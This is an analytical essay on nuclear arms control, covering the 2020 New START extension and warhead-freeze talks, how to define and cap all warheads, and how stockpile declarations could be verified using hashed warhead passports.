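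Three days later, on 16 October, Putin proposed extending New START "unconditionally for at least a year". Russia had been seeking a five-year extension, so this moved toward the American position on length. But he did not specifically mention a freeze on all warheads. O'Brien rejected the proposal on Twitter the same day, calling it a "non-starter". He claimed that Russia had seemed willing to accept the extension and the freeze together after the Geneva meeting, and he warned of a costly arms race.

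The Russian Foreign Ministry changed its position on 20 October. It offered to extend New START for one year and, for the same period, to "undertake a political commitment to 'freeze'" the number of nuclear warheads that each side possessed (quoted in Reif and Bugos, 2020, *New START in Limbo Ahead of U.S. Election*). The offer held "only and exclusively" if the United States attached no additional demands to the freeze. The State Department welcomed the statement and said that American negotiators were ready to meet immediately "to finalize a verifiable agreement", but verification was an additional demand, which Russia had just excluded.

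Billingslea said on television that evening that the two countries were "very, very close to a deal". Two days later Putin repeated the offer, and Ryabkov told the Russian news agency Interfax that Russia had now made two concessions, the shorter extension and the freeze. He said it was the Americans' turn and that they should drop their demand for monitoring. In another interview he warned that insisting on monitoring would destroy any chance of agreement and that Russia was prepared to let New START expire. On 27 October he said the two sides were still exchanging documents. The next day O'Brien told an audience that a deal was likely "if we can get through the verification issues".

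It remains unclear whether the two governments had agreed on anything in early October. Reif and Bugos could not tell whether Russia had accepted the freeze in principle at Geneva or changed its mind between 16 and 20 October. The statement of 20 October made Billingslea's claim look more credible, since within a week Moscow had accepted a freeze that its negotiator had called unacceptable. One possibility, which nothing public confirms, is that Patrushev showed interest in a freeze but said nothing about verification. O'Brien could then have believed he had a deal, and Ryabkov could have honestly denied it.

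### What each side meant by a freeze

Both governments were now offering a one-year freeze on all warheads, but they meant different things by it. The American terms below come mostly from an unnamed official who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, as reported by Reif and Bugos. The Arms Control Association's *Fate of New START Hinges on Biden* lists what Russia excluded.

| | American offer | Russian offer |
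|---|---|---|
| Form | Political agreement, one year | Political commitment, one year |
| Definition of a warhead | To be agreed | None |
| Declared total | All warheads on delivery systems of any range, and all in storage | None |
| Checks | Monitors outside warhead production plants, after technical talks | None |
| Use of the year | Turn the freeze into a treaty that includes China | Talks between the two countries on everything affecting strategic stability |

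On 20 October, the PBS correspondent Nick Schifrin told Billingslea that verifying a cap would require a declaration of the stockpile, additional monitoring and an agreed definition of a warhead, and that the United States seemed to have none of these. Billingslea did not claim to have any of them. He replied that verification had always been "an intrinsic part" of an arms control deal, and that it was all the more important because Russia had broken nearly every agreement it had made. He also said that Russia had historically wanted verification too and had included the idea in its own proposals.

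Ryabkov thought that the Americans wanted "verification for the verification's sake". Russia was willing to discuss verification after the extension, which would allow time for negotiations. Washington wanted Russia to commit to verification before the extension, so the two sides disagreed mainly about timing.

Ryabkov's complaint has some merit. The United States had accepted unverified promises before, including the pledges of 1991 and 1992. According to the unnamed official, the monitors did not have to be in place immediately; Russia only had to agree to technical talks on how to introduce them. Negotiators had never worked out such a system for warhead plants, so the freeze would probably have ended before the first monitor arrived, and the demand for monitors could hardly have protected the United States during that year.

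The argument does not hold for the declared total, because Russia could have provided that number in a day. Without it, the freeze would have had no defined level for either side. American estimates of Russia's nonstrategic arsenal are so imprecise that Russia could have added several hundred warheads without Washington being sure of it. The pledges of 1991 and 1992 had already shown this problem. If Washington had accepted Moscow's version, it could have accused Russia of cheating but could not have proved it. Russia would have been in the same position whenever the United States kept its own total secret.

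Accounts also differ on how much Washington demanded. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said on 12 November that the Americans wanted Russia to "recount" its warheads, show which category each belonged to and "immediately establish control" over the plants that made them. He added that American inspectors had sat outside Russian military plants in the 1990s and that Russia would not go back to that system. Those inspectors counted missiles, however, and no treaty had ever placed monitors outside a Russian warhead plant. Lavrov's claim that the Americans wanted control of the plants immediately contradicts what the American official told the *Wall Street Journal*. Both had reasons to slant their accounts, the official to make the demand sound modest and Lavrov to make it sound intrusive, and the documents that would settle this are not public.

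Billingslea's plan was better suited to a freeze than to a permanent cap. He wanted to watch the production complexes from outside to check that the United States and Russia were not making more warheads than they brought in for dismantlement. If every plant is known, this can show that a country's total is not rising, but not how many warheads it has. In Stanford FSI's *Hope for Nuclear Arms Control?*, a commentary published the day after the Russian statement, Pifer wrote that accounting for all warheads would presumably require monitoring at storage sites, and perhaps access to them. These sites are among the most sensitive in either country. He expected a long negotiation and thought it might need new technology.

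Both governments argued hard over checks that would barely have started before the freeze ended, most likely because they were thinking about the next treaty. Billingslea said that Russia's acceptance in principle "now sets the floor for future arms control discussions". If Russia had also agreed to discuss monitors outside its warhead plants, later American negotiators would have started from there, and both governments could see this. Washington also had a domestic reason to press for checks. In 2010 the Senate had declared that any further agreement obliging the United States to limit its forces in a militarily significant way had to be a treaty. A lasting cap would therefore have needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate, which had already asked for verifiable cuts in tactical weapons.

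Some observers doubted that either government wanted a deal. Reif and Bugos pointed out that the Trump administration had waited more than three years to begin serious talks, and Billingslea had said it would be "extremely happy" to let New START expire. Ryabkov had made clear that Moscow did not want to give Trump a success before the election. Joe Biden had promised to extend New START without conditions if he won. Billingslea denied that this weakened his position, but it must have, because Russia had little reason to make concessions for an extension in October when it might get a longer one without conditions in January.

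### The extension of February 2021

The talks continued for a while after Biden won. On 9 November Deputy Secretary of State Stephen Biegun said that two obstacles remained, how to define a warhead and the American demand for verification, but that the administration was still prepared to go ahead. *New START Deal to Wait for Biden* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that Ryabkov confirmed Russia's offer the next day, again on condition that the United States added nothing to it. Ryabkov saw "nothing new" in the American position and no basis for an agreement.

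Billingslea tried to commit the next administration to his terms. In remarks on 17 November, he called an overall limit the minimum for every future deal with Russia and said that any agreement that failed to cap all warheads "should be regarded as an abject failure". He said that extending New START without using "Putin's acquiescence to an overall warhead limit" would show a lack of negotiating skill. Other arms control experts answered that Biden had no duty to honor a deal that had not been concluded, would last only a year and lacked essential details.

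Billingslea was right that this was new for Russia, which had never before accepted, even in principle, a numerical limit that would apply to its nonstrategic warheads. The pledges of 1991 and 1992 and the Helsinki statement had set no ceiling on these warheads. The statement of 20 October covered the warheads "each side possesses", with no exception for range or storage. For the length of the freeze, Russia had also dropped its insistence on dealing with missile defense and other American weapons at the same time.

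But "acquiescence to an overall warhead limit" overstated what Russia had accepted. Russia refused to declare its total, as it had in 1995, and refused to agree on a definition of what would be counted. Without a definition, it could later have argued that some of its older tactical weapons were outside the freeze. It was also unclear whether Moscow would go beyond one year. Pifer asked whether Russia would return to its earlier conditions when negotiating a binding treaty. The Foreign Ministry had already suggested that it would, saying it wanted to use the year for negotiations on "all factors affecting strategic stability", the phrase under which Russia usually raises missile defense.

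The offer was therefore worth less than Billingslea claimed, but an American negotiator can now cite a Russian government statement that accepts the principle of freezing every warhead. No such statement existed in 2010, when Obama described his aim in Prague. The harder part was still to be negotiated, and Russia's position on it had barely changed in 25 years.

Biden took office on 20 January 2021, 16 days before New START was due to expire. His advisers had debated whether to extend it for the full five years or for only one or two, to keep some pressure on Russia to negotiate. Nearly 30 American arms control experts had urged him to choose the full five years. In October 2020, two senators, the Democrat Chris Van Hollen and the Republican Todd Young, had written to Trump urging him to extend the treaty without delay, though they said a freeze might accompany the extension. Russia also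 had little time, because Ryabkov had warned that it would have to complete something equivalent to ratification.

In February 2021 the two governments extended New START to 5 February 2026, without a warhead freeze. The Russian offer of a freeze lapsed because Moscow had tied it to a one-year extension, which was no longer needed. Biden's choice is easy to defend, because negotiators could not have defined a warhead, exchanged totals and agreed on monitoring in the 16 days available, and a freeze without those things would have added little to the treaty. Pifer had argued that a full extension would bring five more years of limits on Russia's strategic forces and of information about them, without constraining American plans for new weapons, but the information from Russia stopped in 2022.

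Billingslea was right that the extension had a drawback, because once Russia had all five years, the United States could no longer offer an extension in return for a cap on all warheads.

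## Deciding what counts as a warhead and setting the ceiling

When the 2020 talks ended, American and Russian negotiators had still not agreed on what counts as a warhead. Including retired warheads would by itself raise each country's total by more than a thousand, so a drafter has to settle the definition before choosing a ceiling.

### When a device becomes a warhead and when it stops being one

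New START did not have to describe the explosive device, because inspectors could count reentry vehicles and assume that each one held a warhead. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021) explain in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, a set of proposals from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that this assumption was safe because a modern reentry vehicle has room for only one warhead and a country gains nothing by claiming that an empty one is loaded. A cap on all warheads also has to cover bombs, torpedoes and stored warheads, so its text has to describe the device itself.

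Pomper and colleagues warn that a universal definition of a warhead could be hard to write because technicians regularly replace parts and configurations differ greatly between types. If a treaty defined a warhead by its parts, a country could remove one, store it nearby and report a lower total. A definition by size or shape would be hard to write into a treaty because the United States classifies the weights and dimensions of warhead components. Designers could also evade it by making a new type slightly too large or too small to count.

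Acton and colleagues propose counting a warhead from the time fissile material and conventional high explosive, "or any other energetic material", are first assembled within a single device until they are no longer assembled together. In most nuclear weapons, the explosive squeezes a core of plutonium or uranium until a chain reaction starts. "Any other energetic material" presumably covers simpler designs that use a propellant to fire one piece of uranium into another.

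Under this rule, a warhead without its tritium bottle still counts, as it already does in the American stockpile. A warhead also counts while technicians replace its battery or fuze. During dismantlement, it counts until they separate the explosive from the core, even if they have already removed the casing and electronics.

Deeper repairs create a gap in the count, because a warhead rebuilt at the factory drops out of the total when workers take it apart and returns when they reassemble it. This would affect Russia more than the United States. Acton and colleagues cite a 2001 estimate that Russian cores lasted only seven to fifteen years, whereas some American warheads are more than forty years old. If Russia rebuilt all 4,400 of its warheads on that schedule, between 290 and 630 would pass through its plants each year. If each spent three months disassembled, roughly 70 to 160 would be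 missing from the count at any time. The real number is probably lower, because Russian warheads have likely become more durable since 2001. Drafters could close the gap by counting a warhead under repair until its owner declares it permanently dismantled.

According to Kristensen and colleagues, the new US B61-12 and B61-13 bombs contain modified nuclear explosive packages from older B61 models. A treaty that tracked individual warheads would need a rule for whether a rebuilt bomb is the old warhead or a new one. The distinction matters little for a cap on the total, as long as each rebuilt bomb is counted exactly once.

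The rule does not count stored cores. This is its largest omission, since the cores at Pantex outnumber the warheads in the American stockpile by more than five to one. Counting each core as a warhead would make the total meaningless, because a core cannot explode without the components around it. But ignoring the cores would let a country dismantle warheads to meet the ceiling and keep what it needed to rebuild them. A separate declaration of stored cores would be a reasonable compromise, because it would show how much rebuilding was possible, though it would not prevent it.

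The proposed wording would also fail to count a weapon whose core is stored separately. Some early American bombs had removable cores, which crews inserted shortly before use. Modern warheads are sealed, so this loophole is closed in practice, but a careful drafter would also count any device designed to receive a core quickly.

Retired warheads cause the most disagreement. Many American experts would leave them out. Acton and colleagues would include them, because a retired warhead in its container looks the same as a usable one and both countries store the two kinds together. Warheads can also stay retired for years before they are dismantled. Kristensen and colleagues report that the United States took about 15 years to dismantle its 400 W84 cruise missile warheads. Some American warheads may also be waiting outside the stockpile for reuse, which is another reason to include retired ones.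 If retired warheads were exempt, a government could comply with a lower ceiling by reclassifying usable warheads as retired.

### Where 92 and 45 percent came from

Billingslea argued for a total cap by telling National Public Radio on 20 October 2020 that New START constrained 92 percent of the entire American arsenal but 45 percent or less of Russia's. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo repeated the figures the next day. Neither man defined "arsenal". The Federation of American Scientists' *US Officials Give Confusing Comparisons Of US And Russian Nuclear Forces* (2020) tested several possible meanings, and none matched the figures exactly.

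The table below repeats the exercise. The first three rows use the 2026 estimates, which are close to the Federation's 2020 stockpile estimates of about 3,800 and 4,310.

| Warheads treated as covered | Warheads treated as the arsenal | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those New START counted | Whole stockpile | 38% | 35% |
| Those on missiles and at bomber bases | Whole stockpile | 45% | 41% |
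| All those assigned to treaty-limited launchers, including the reserve | Whole stockpile | 95% | 59% |
| The limit of 1,550 | 1,550 plus tactical warheads (150 American, 2,000 Russian) | 91% | 44% |
| Billingslea's figures | Not explained | 92% | 45% or less |

Counting deployed warheads gives a figure far from his for the United States. Counting every warhead assigned to a treaty-limited missile or bomber comes close to his American figure, but it gives 59 percent for Russia, far above his number. Many of these warheads were also in storage, outside the limit, so it is a stretch to say that the treaty "constrains" them.

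The calculation in the fourth row comes closest. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, suggested it to the Federation's analysts, who thought it might be the most likely explanation. It divides the treaty limit by the sum of that limit and each country's tactical warheads. To produce 92 and 45 percent, the United States would need about 135 tactical warheads and Russia about 1,890. The Russian number is within the official American estimate, but the American one is well below the 230 or so that Acton and colleagues gave a year later, so the calculation may have left out many of the bombs stored in the United States.

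The percentages could also refer to launchers. The United States had 800 launchers under the treaty in 2020 and Russia had 764. For the percentages to be right, the United States would have needed about 70 nuclear launchers outside the treaty, which might have been fighter-bombers, and Russia about 934. The Federation's analysts asked the State Department which meaning was correct but had received no answer when they published.

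If Podvig's explanation is right, the contrast depends on omitting the reserve. The United States had about 2,000 strategic warheads in storage, and including them lowers the share of its stockpile covered by the treaty to about Russia's level. Billingslea's percentages therefore left out much of what the freeze he was then proposing would have limited. He had a point about tactical weapons, but his figures made the treaty look lopsided even though it covered similar shares of the two stockpiles.

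### A freeze, an equal ceiling or a sublimit

The simplest ceiling is a freeze at existing numbers, because nobody has to dismantle anything and the negotiators do not have to agree on a figure. But a freeze today would allow Russia 4,400 warheads and the United States 3,700. Pifer (2016) argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Choices for the Next Administration* that equality with Russia mattered less for strategic stability than it once had, but could still matter politically because a large gap might worry American allies. The Senate would probably object too, since it asked in 2010 for talks to address the disparity in tactical weapons.

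An equal ceiling with freedom to mix would set the same total for the United States and Russia and let each decide which warheads to keep. Pifer argued that two imbalances would offset each other. In 2016, by the estimates he used, the United States had about 1,300 more strategic warheads in reserve than Russia, and Russia had about 1,500 more tactical warheads. Each country would give up some of its advantage, and neither would have to accept a limit aimed only at the category in which it led.

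The American lead in reserve warheads and the Russian lead in tactical warheads offset each other less evenly now than when Pifer made his proposal. On the 2026 estimates, the American lead is 1,020 and the Russian lead is 1,594. Russia also has slightly more deployed strategic warheads. An equal ceiling would therefore require Russia to make larger cuts, relative to the United States, than it would have then.

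Either kind of ceiling would need a sublimit to prevent uploading. Pifer proposed a total of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads for each country, including no more than 1,000 deployed strategic warheads. In his summary, he put the total at 2,200. He would have limited retired warheads separately and cut deployed missiles and bombers from 700 to 500 and launchers from 800 to 575. For the rest of the total, Russia could keep mostly tactical warheads and the United States mostly reserve ones, as he thought each preferred.

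Pifer's sublimit matched the low end of the range that President Obama had offered in 2013. According to Pifer, Obama's officials had considered limits of 700 to 800 and even 300 to 400 deployed warheads but rejected them as going too far too quickly. Pifer thought limits that low could also be controversial in the Senate if tactical weapons remained unlimited.

The effect of a sublimit depends on what "deployed" means. If only warheads on missiles count as deployed, a sublimit of 1,000 would require the United States to remove about 370 today and Russia about 596. If weapons stored at bomber bases also count, the reductions rise to 670 and 796. American negotiators reportedly suggested counting the weapons at bomber bases during the New START talks, and Russia refused. Pifer considered a compromise that would count each bomber as two or three warheads instead of one.

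Acton and colleagues instead propose a warhead treaty with one equal ceiling covering every warhead, including retired ones, and no sublimit of its own. But they assume that New START or a similar treaty would remain in force alongside it and limit deployed warheads. Both countries would have five years to get under the ceiling, and neither could increase its total in the meantime. The treaty would last 15 years.

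They give no figure for the ceiling and say only that it should require "modest reductions" from both sides. They are cautious because hidden warheads matter more as the permitted total falls. Pifer thought a couple of hundred undeclared warheads would probably have little effect on the strategic balance even at a ceiling of 2,500. A high initial ceiling is sensible when nobody has used the inspection system before.

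Acton and colleagues also mention a partial step, in which New START's replacement could limit all warheads at missile, submarine and bomber bases, whether mounted or in storage. This would cover the warheads that crews could load soonest and give inspectors practice at inspecting storage buildings. But it would leave out the central depots, and Acton's group worries that the added complexity could derail the negotiations.

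### Proposals since 2025

Many of the proposals analysts made as New START ran out were less ambitious than a total cap. Knox wanted both countries to keep the old deployed limits for a year while they negotiated a successor. *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025) recommended the same interim step, followed by a new treaty. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, suggested an informal deal between Trump and Putin to maintain the existing caps until a broader agreement was ready. These proposals were meant to preserve existing limits when there was no time to devise new ones, and they do not reject a limit on all warheads.

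In 2021, Acton and colleagues advised against including all warheads in the next treaty, although their chapter on the subject calls such an agreement America's holy grail. They wanted New START's successor to cover only strategic arms because they feared that adding tactical weapons would overload the negotiations and cause them to collapse. They also thought unsolved verification problems would prevent a total cap even if both governments wanted one.

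In *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, Weaver (2026) argued that the United States should not keep even New START's limits on deployed forces. He cited a Pentagon forecast that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. He reasoned that US strategic forces will eventually have to grow well beyond those limits if the United States wants to be able to fight Russia and China at the same time without changing its strategy. He also complained that Russia was developing weapons that the treaty did not count, including the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon nuclear torpedo.

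Weaver's two arguments, though not written about a total cap, have different implications for one. His argument from China is mainly an argument against a sublimit. With a ceiling at the present 3,700 and no sublimit, the United States could more than double its deployed strategic warheads by drawing on storage. The ceiling would constrain American planners only if they wanted more than that. His complaint about new Russian weapons is a reason to prefer a total cap, which would count every warhead regardless of what carried it. Kristensen and colleagues' table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) already lists 72 warheads for the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that Weaver suspects is really a long-range one. A total cap would include those warheads without anyone having to settle the dispute over the missile's range.

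Rose Gottemoeller takes a position between Weaver's and Knox's. Gottemoeller (2025) told the Senate that new negotiations would be valuable if they limited a Russian increase and controlled "a Chinese rush to parity". But she also wanted the United States to plan for a possible increase in its own deployed weapons, which would be hard to reconcile with a sublimit as low as Pifer's.

Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution would give up all binding ceilings. *Disciplined ambiguity replaces binding treaties in new nuclear arms control proposal*, from the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, describes their plan. Governments would endorse approximate benchmarks for their arsenals, exchange data and make statements about their forces, with the aim of limiting uncertainty without trying to eliminate it. Such a benchmark could cover all warheads and would be easier to agree on than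 a treaty. It would share some weaknesses of the 1991 and 1992 pledges, though the data exchange would make it better than those pledges in that respect.

The Trump administration has not adopted any of these ideas. It wants a new and better treaty instead, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

### What an equal ceiling of 3,000 would do

If the United States and Russia each accepted a limit of 3,000 warheads, leaving retired ones aside for now, the United States would have to give up 700, or 19 percent of its stockpile, and Russia 1,400, or 32 percent. That limit is arbitrary, but it falls between today's stockpiles and Pifer's proposal. At Pifer's 2,200, the United States would have to give up 1,500 warheads, or 41 percent, and Russia 2,200, or 50 percent.

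The effect on upload capacity depends on which warheads each country gives up. The table shows how many strategic warheads each could now add to its missiles and bomber bases. The American figures are Knox's, based on 2025 estimates, and the Russian figures are derived from the table by Kristensen and colleagues.

| | United States | Russia | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 480 | 386 | Days to weeks |
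| Submarines | 950 | 224 | Months |
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 200 | Years |
| Total | 1,830 | 810 | |

The United States could increase its deployed strategic warheads from 1,670 to 3,500, or about 110 percent. Russia could go from 1,796 to 2,606, or 45 percent. In 2023, Kristensen and colleagues put Russia's maximum increase at 60 percent, but their newer estimates imply less. Knox cites some analysts who think Russia could add thousands, because it may have more warheads than outsiders know of and can make new ones faster than the United States.

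Under the ceiling of 3,000, the United States would probably take its 700 warheads from the reserve. It has only 200 tactical bombs and would want to keep them for its allies. That would leave 1,130 warheads for upload. Russia has more of a choice:

- It could take all 1,400 from its tactical warheads, keeping 394 of them and its entire upload capacity of 810. The American lead in upload capacity would shrink from 1,020 to 320.
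- It could scrap its strategic reserve and another 590 tactical warheads. It would keep 1,204 tactical warheads but have nothing left to upload, and the American lead would grow to 1,130.

Russia would probably choose something in between. Whatever it chose, an equal total would not produce equal upload capacity, and the United States could not be sure of a large cut in tactical warheads. The ceiling also would not slow uploading. For example, the United States could give up the 400 warheads for its land-based missiles, which would take years to load, and another 300 for its submarines, and still have all 480 bomber weapons that it could move within weeks.

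Adding a sublimit of 1,000 warheads on missiles would require the United States to take about 370 warheads off its missiles. If it had already met the ceiling of 3,000, it could put them in storage, raising its reserve from 1,130 to 1,500. It could still eventually deploy up to 2,800 strategic warheads, though it would start from a lower level and need more time to get there. This is a good reason to combine a sublimit with fewer missiles and bombers, as Pifer did, because a stored warhead cannot be deployed without a launcher. A limit of 500 missiles and bombers would have required the United States to give up 200 of those it planned to keep.

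Including retired warheads brings the American total to 5,042 and the Russian total to 5,420, which narrows the gap from 700 to 378. Under a ceiling of 4,700, the United States would have to eliminate 342 warheads and Russia 720, but both could do so entirely from their retired warheads. No equal ceiling of 4,400 or more would force either country to cut its stockpile of usable warheads.

Counting retired warheads under the ceiling would ensure that cuts lead to dismantlement. If the ceiling of 3,000 excluded them, the United States could comply by declaring 700 warheads retired and transferring them to the Department of Energy, where they might wait decades to be dismantled. If it included them, the United States would have to dismantle 2,042 warheads, or about 408 a year over the five years that Acton and colleagues suggest. That is six times the 2023 rate but less than half the average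 of the 1990s. Pifer's separate limit on retired warheads would also stop them from piling up.

It is also uncertain which country would have to dismantle more. The Department of Energy's figure of about 2,000 retired warheads would put the American total near 5,700, above Russia's estimated 5,420, so the United States would have to make the larger cut. Acton and colleagues expected Russia to be at a disadvantage in the long run. Russia replaces its warheads more often, so it is likely to have more of them waiting for dismantlement, and an equal ceiling on all warheads would leave it with fewer usable ones. They thought this could be tolerable if the difference stayed small. Both governments would want to know the other's retired total before agreeing to count it.

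### Whether unlike warheads should count the same

A single total counts very different weapons equally. Russia's SS-18 missile carries warheads of 500 to 800 kilotons and can reach the United States. Russia also has 68 warheads of about 10 kilotons for the interceptors around Moscow, and about 200 low-yield warheads for air defense. Scrapping an old interceptor warhead would count as much toward the limit as scrapping one from an SS-18. An American critic could fairly say that the United States would be trading usable strategic warheads for weapons that Russia might have retired anyway.

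Acton and colleagues are unconvinced by governments' traditional argument for treating tactical weapons separately, which is that they are less powerful and less likely to start an all-out nuclear war. They argue that any nuclear explosion would have strategic consequences, and that some weapons that count as nonstrategic, such as sea-launched cruise missiles, can reach targets deep inside the other country. The United States has also put low-yield warheads on some of its submarine missiles, and these could be used like tactical weapons.

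A treaty could in principle give different weights to different warheads, but inspectors would have to know which type was in each container, and neither country's secrecy rules allow them to look. They cannot readily distinguish stored strategic warheads from tactical ones without looking inside. Warheads on missiles are easier to distinguish because the type of missile indicates their purpose, so a sublimit on deployed strategic warheads can specifically limit the most dangerous weapons without requiring inspectors to open any containers.

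These replies justify counting all warheads equally in the total, but they do not fully answer the objection. NATO's main worry is that Russia could seize territory in the Baltic states and threaten to use tactical weapons if the alliance fought back. Acton and colleagues doubt whether a total cap would address that threat. Under a ceiling of 3,000, Russia could keep 1,204 tactical warheads, six times as many as the United States has. A second sublimit, on tactical warheads alone, would address the threat more directly. But Russia could evade it by declaring some of them strategic reserves, and inspectors looking at closed containers could not prove otherwise.

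## Declaring the stockpile without exposing it

Under any ceiling, each country would first have to state how many warheads it had. Both sides would count every later change from this baseline declaration. In 2020, Russia refused to give even a total. A more detailed declaration is more useful to inspectors but riskier for the country that makes it.

### What a baseline declaration contains

In *Stockpile declarations*, Fetter (2003) distinguished four levels of detail. The table pairs each with its use and its main risk.

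| Detail declared | What the other side can do with it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of warheads | Compare it with the ceiling and with intelligence estimates | Little, unless the arsenal is small |
| Number of each type, active and inactive | Judge how many warheads are ready for upload | Which weapons are ready for use |
| Number at each site | Visit a site and count | Targets for a strike or a theft |
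| Serial number, location and history of each warhead | Pick warheads at random and check them | Maintenance patterns that hint at reliability and service life |

Even declaring a total can be dangerous for a country with few warheads. If an enemy has located 40 warheads and the country declares 40, the enemy learns that a surprise attack might disarm the country. Lists of warhead sites are riskier still. Fetter thought that the United States, Russia, Britain and France could safely exchange them, because an attacker cannot find their submarines at sea, but that China should wait until its forces could survive an attack. China still keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, so a list of its depots would remain sensitive.

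Thieves would be most interested in movements, since warheads are most vulnerable when traveling by road or rail. A declaration can avoid this risk by covering only past journeys. Disclosing locations can also cause political trouble. Fetter expected the United States to be especially reluctant to name its bases in Europe, where publicity might lead to protests.

The American declaration of 3,748 warheads as of September 2023 is at the top level of the table. It was useful to analysts, but inspectors could not have checked it. Finding 50 warheads in one bunker would not have shown whether the total was correct. If the United States had declared 50 warheads for that bunker, the same visit would have tested the declaration.

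An itemized list would let inspectors test a declaration by checking a random sample of warheads instead of the whole stockpile. Fetter calculated that if a tenth of the warheads at a large site had false identifiers, a random check of 20 would find at least one of them 88 percent of the time, and a check of 30 would do so 96 percent.

The draft treaty protocol in *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a testable declaration involves. The United States and Russia would list every depot, warhead plant, transfer point and secure parking area, with the number and type of warheads at each. They would also declare the containers, handling equipment, trucks and railcars, and supply site diagrams, transport routes and expected journey times. Each warhead would have its own code. Warheads would be allowed only at listed sites or on listed routes, so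 finding one elsewhere would prove a violation.

Plutonium is harder to declare than warheads. A government knows exactly how many warheads and finished cores it has, but some of its other plutonium is in pipes, tanks and waste, where it is hard to measure. In the 1990s, the American stock calculated from production records was 2.8 tonnes larger than the best estimate of the actual stock. Fetter saw no evidence that any plutonium had gone missing and attributed the difference to errors in measurement and record-keeping. Still, 2.8 tonnes would be enough for 280 warheads, even at 10 kilograms each, which is more than a modern warhead needs. A government could declare its stored cores exactly if it listed them separately from the rest of its plutonium.

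### What Russia shared between 1995 and 2013

Russia has shared more about its warheads than its position in 2020 would suggest. After the Soviet Union broke up, the US Congress created the Cooperative Threat Reduction program to help secure Soviet weapons. Under this program, the Pentagon worked with the Russian defense ministry's nuclear directorate from 1995 to 2013. William Moon, who managed the Pentagon's work on warhead security, writes in an article for the Stimson Center that the cooperation began cautiously. The Americans bought 50 kilometers of fencing with sensors, but the Russians insisted on shipping and installing it themselves because they were not ready to share information about the sites.

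The two sides then discussed record-keeping. Each Russian warhead had a paper passport that recorded every shipment, every replaced part and everyone who had access to it, from its delivery to the military until its return to the atomic energy agency. Depots faxed their figures to headquarters, and a full count took two to three weeks. The United States offered a computerized system based on software from the American company Oracle. The Russians feared that the software would be used to spy on them, so Oracle let their experts read its code in a secure room in California where electronics, paper and pens were not allowed.

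The system cost the United States about $115 million and eventually served 42 sites. It was originally meant only for warheads due for dismantlement but grew to include all stored warheads in the directorate's custody. The Russians said it could count them within a couple of hours. If it still works, that weakens Lavrov's 2020 complaint about having to "recount" them.

The Americans learned how the Russian database worked but did not see its contents. Russia kept its serial numbers, current operations and dismantlement schedules secret. It also did not let the Americans into the Moscow command center they had paid for once it was finished. Moon says the American database records the same kinds of information, so each side knows roughly what the other could declare.

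According to Pomper and colleagues, the program supported 20 to 70 warhead shipments a year to central depots and dismantlement plants, more than 500 in all. Russia reported the date and exact distance of each shipment 30 days afterward, when the information was no longer useful to a thief. Americans also visited nearly all the Russian storage sites, and Russians visited two American bases.

These reports are a good precedent for sharing old transport records, but a weaker one for a baseline declaration. Russia was receiving equipment and money in return, and nothing it disclosed limited its forces. The date and distance of a train shipment also do not reveal how many warheads were on board.

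### How warhead passports would work

In the technical chapter of *Everything Counts* (Pomper and colleagues, 2022), Moon and his team proposed a way to exchange these records. An old shipment date is fairly harmless on its own, but the complete history of every warhead would reveal too much about how long warheads last and how often they need repair. Moon's team therefore wanted each country to hand over sealed histories and open them a little at a time.

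A government can seal its stockpile declaration with a hash function, a published formula that turns any amount of data into a short string of characters called a hash. Anyone who has the data can compute the hash almost instantly, but it is practically impossible to work out the data from the hash or to find different data that produce the same hash. Handing over the hash therefore commits the government to the data without revealing them.

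Short records need extra protection because an adversary could guess them. If there were 50 sites, 50 kinds of event and 10,000 possible dates, there would be only 25 million possible entries, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within about a minute to see which one matched. To prevent this, the owner adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it and keeps the number secret until it reveals the entry. *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System* (Brown, 2023) reproduces a sample passport with such a number on every line.

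The exchange has three stages:

1. **Baseline.** Each country hashes the whole passport of each warhead and hands over one hash per warhead. The number of hashes is its declared total.
2. **Updates.** When a warhead moves, changes status or undergoes maintenance, its owner hashes the new entry together with the previous hash and hands over the result. Moon expected the two countries to agree on a delay of 30 to 90 days.
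3. **Challenges.** Each country can ask the other to open part of an old entry. It then hashes what it receives and compares the result with the hash it already has.

Moon's team demonstrated this to American officials and experts in December 2022, using 50 invented passports, half of them American and half Russian. No Russian officials took part, and nobody had yet tried to defeat the system.

### One warhead on its way to dismantlement

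The example below follows an imaginary Russian warhead from Pomper and colleagues. The hashes are shortened to four characters.

| Date | What the passport records | Hash given to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| November 2001 to 2 January 2023 | Delivery from the plant, a rail journey, years in central storage and a final audit | 8df9 |
| 8 January 2023 | Selected for dismantlement | b1s5 |
| 3 February 2023 | At rail transfer point 5, with a short-lived component removed | a832 |
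| 5 February 2023 | Given to the atomic energy agency and dismantled | x98y |

When the two countries exchange baselines, the United States receives the hash 8df9 and adds one warhead to Russia's total. It does not learn the warhead's location or age. The other three hashes arrive after the agreed delay. They look like random characters, so Russia would have to reveal the last entry to show that its total had fallen by one.

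Some months later, the United States asks for the date and location behind a832. Russia can disclose these without opening the rest of the entry, because it hashed each item separately and then combined the hashes in pairs until only one was left. Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle tree. If the entry has four items, H is the hash function and each r is a secret random number, the calculation is:

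- h1 = H(r1, 3 February 2023)
- h2 = H(r2, rail transfer point 5)
- h3 = H(r3, transport)
- h4 = H(r4, b1s5)
- a832 = H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4))

Russia discloses the date, the location, r1 and r2, along with the combined hash H(h3, h4). The Americans compute h1 and h2 and then the final hash. If they get a832, the date and location are the ones Russia committed to months earlier. If Russia had since changed the location to transfer point 6, the result would not match. The Americans can then check whether their satellites saw a train at transfer point 5 that day.

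They have learned nothing about the other two items. If Russia also opened the fourth item, they would see b1s5 and could link the journey to the entry before it. By repeating this, they could follow the warhead back to its baseline hash.

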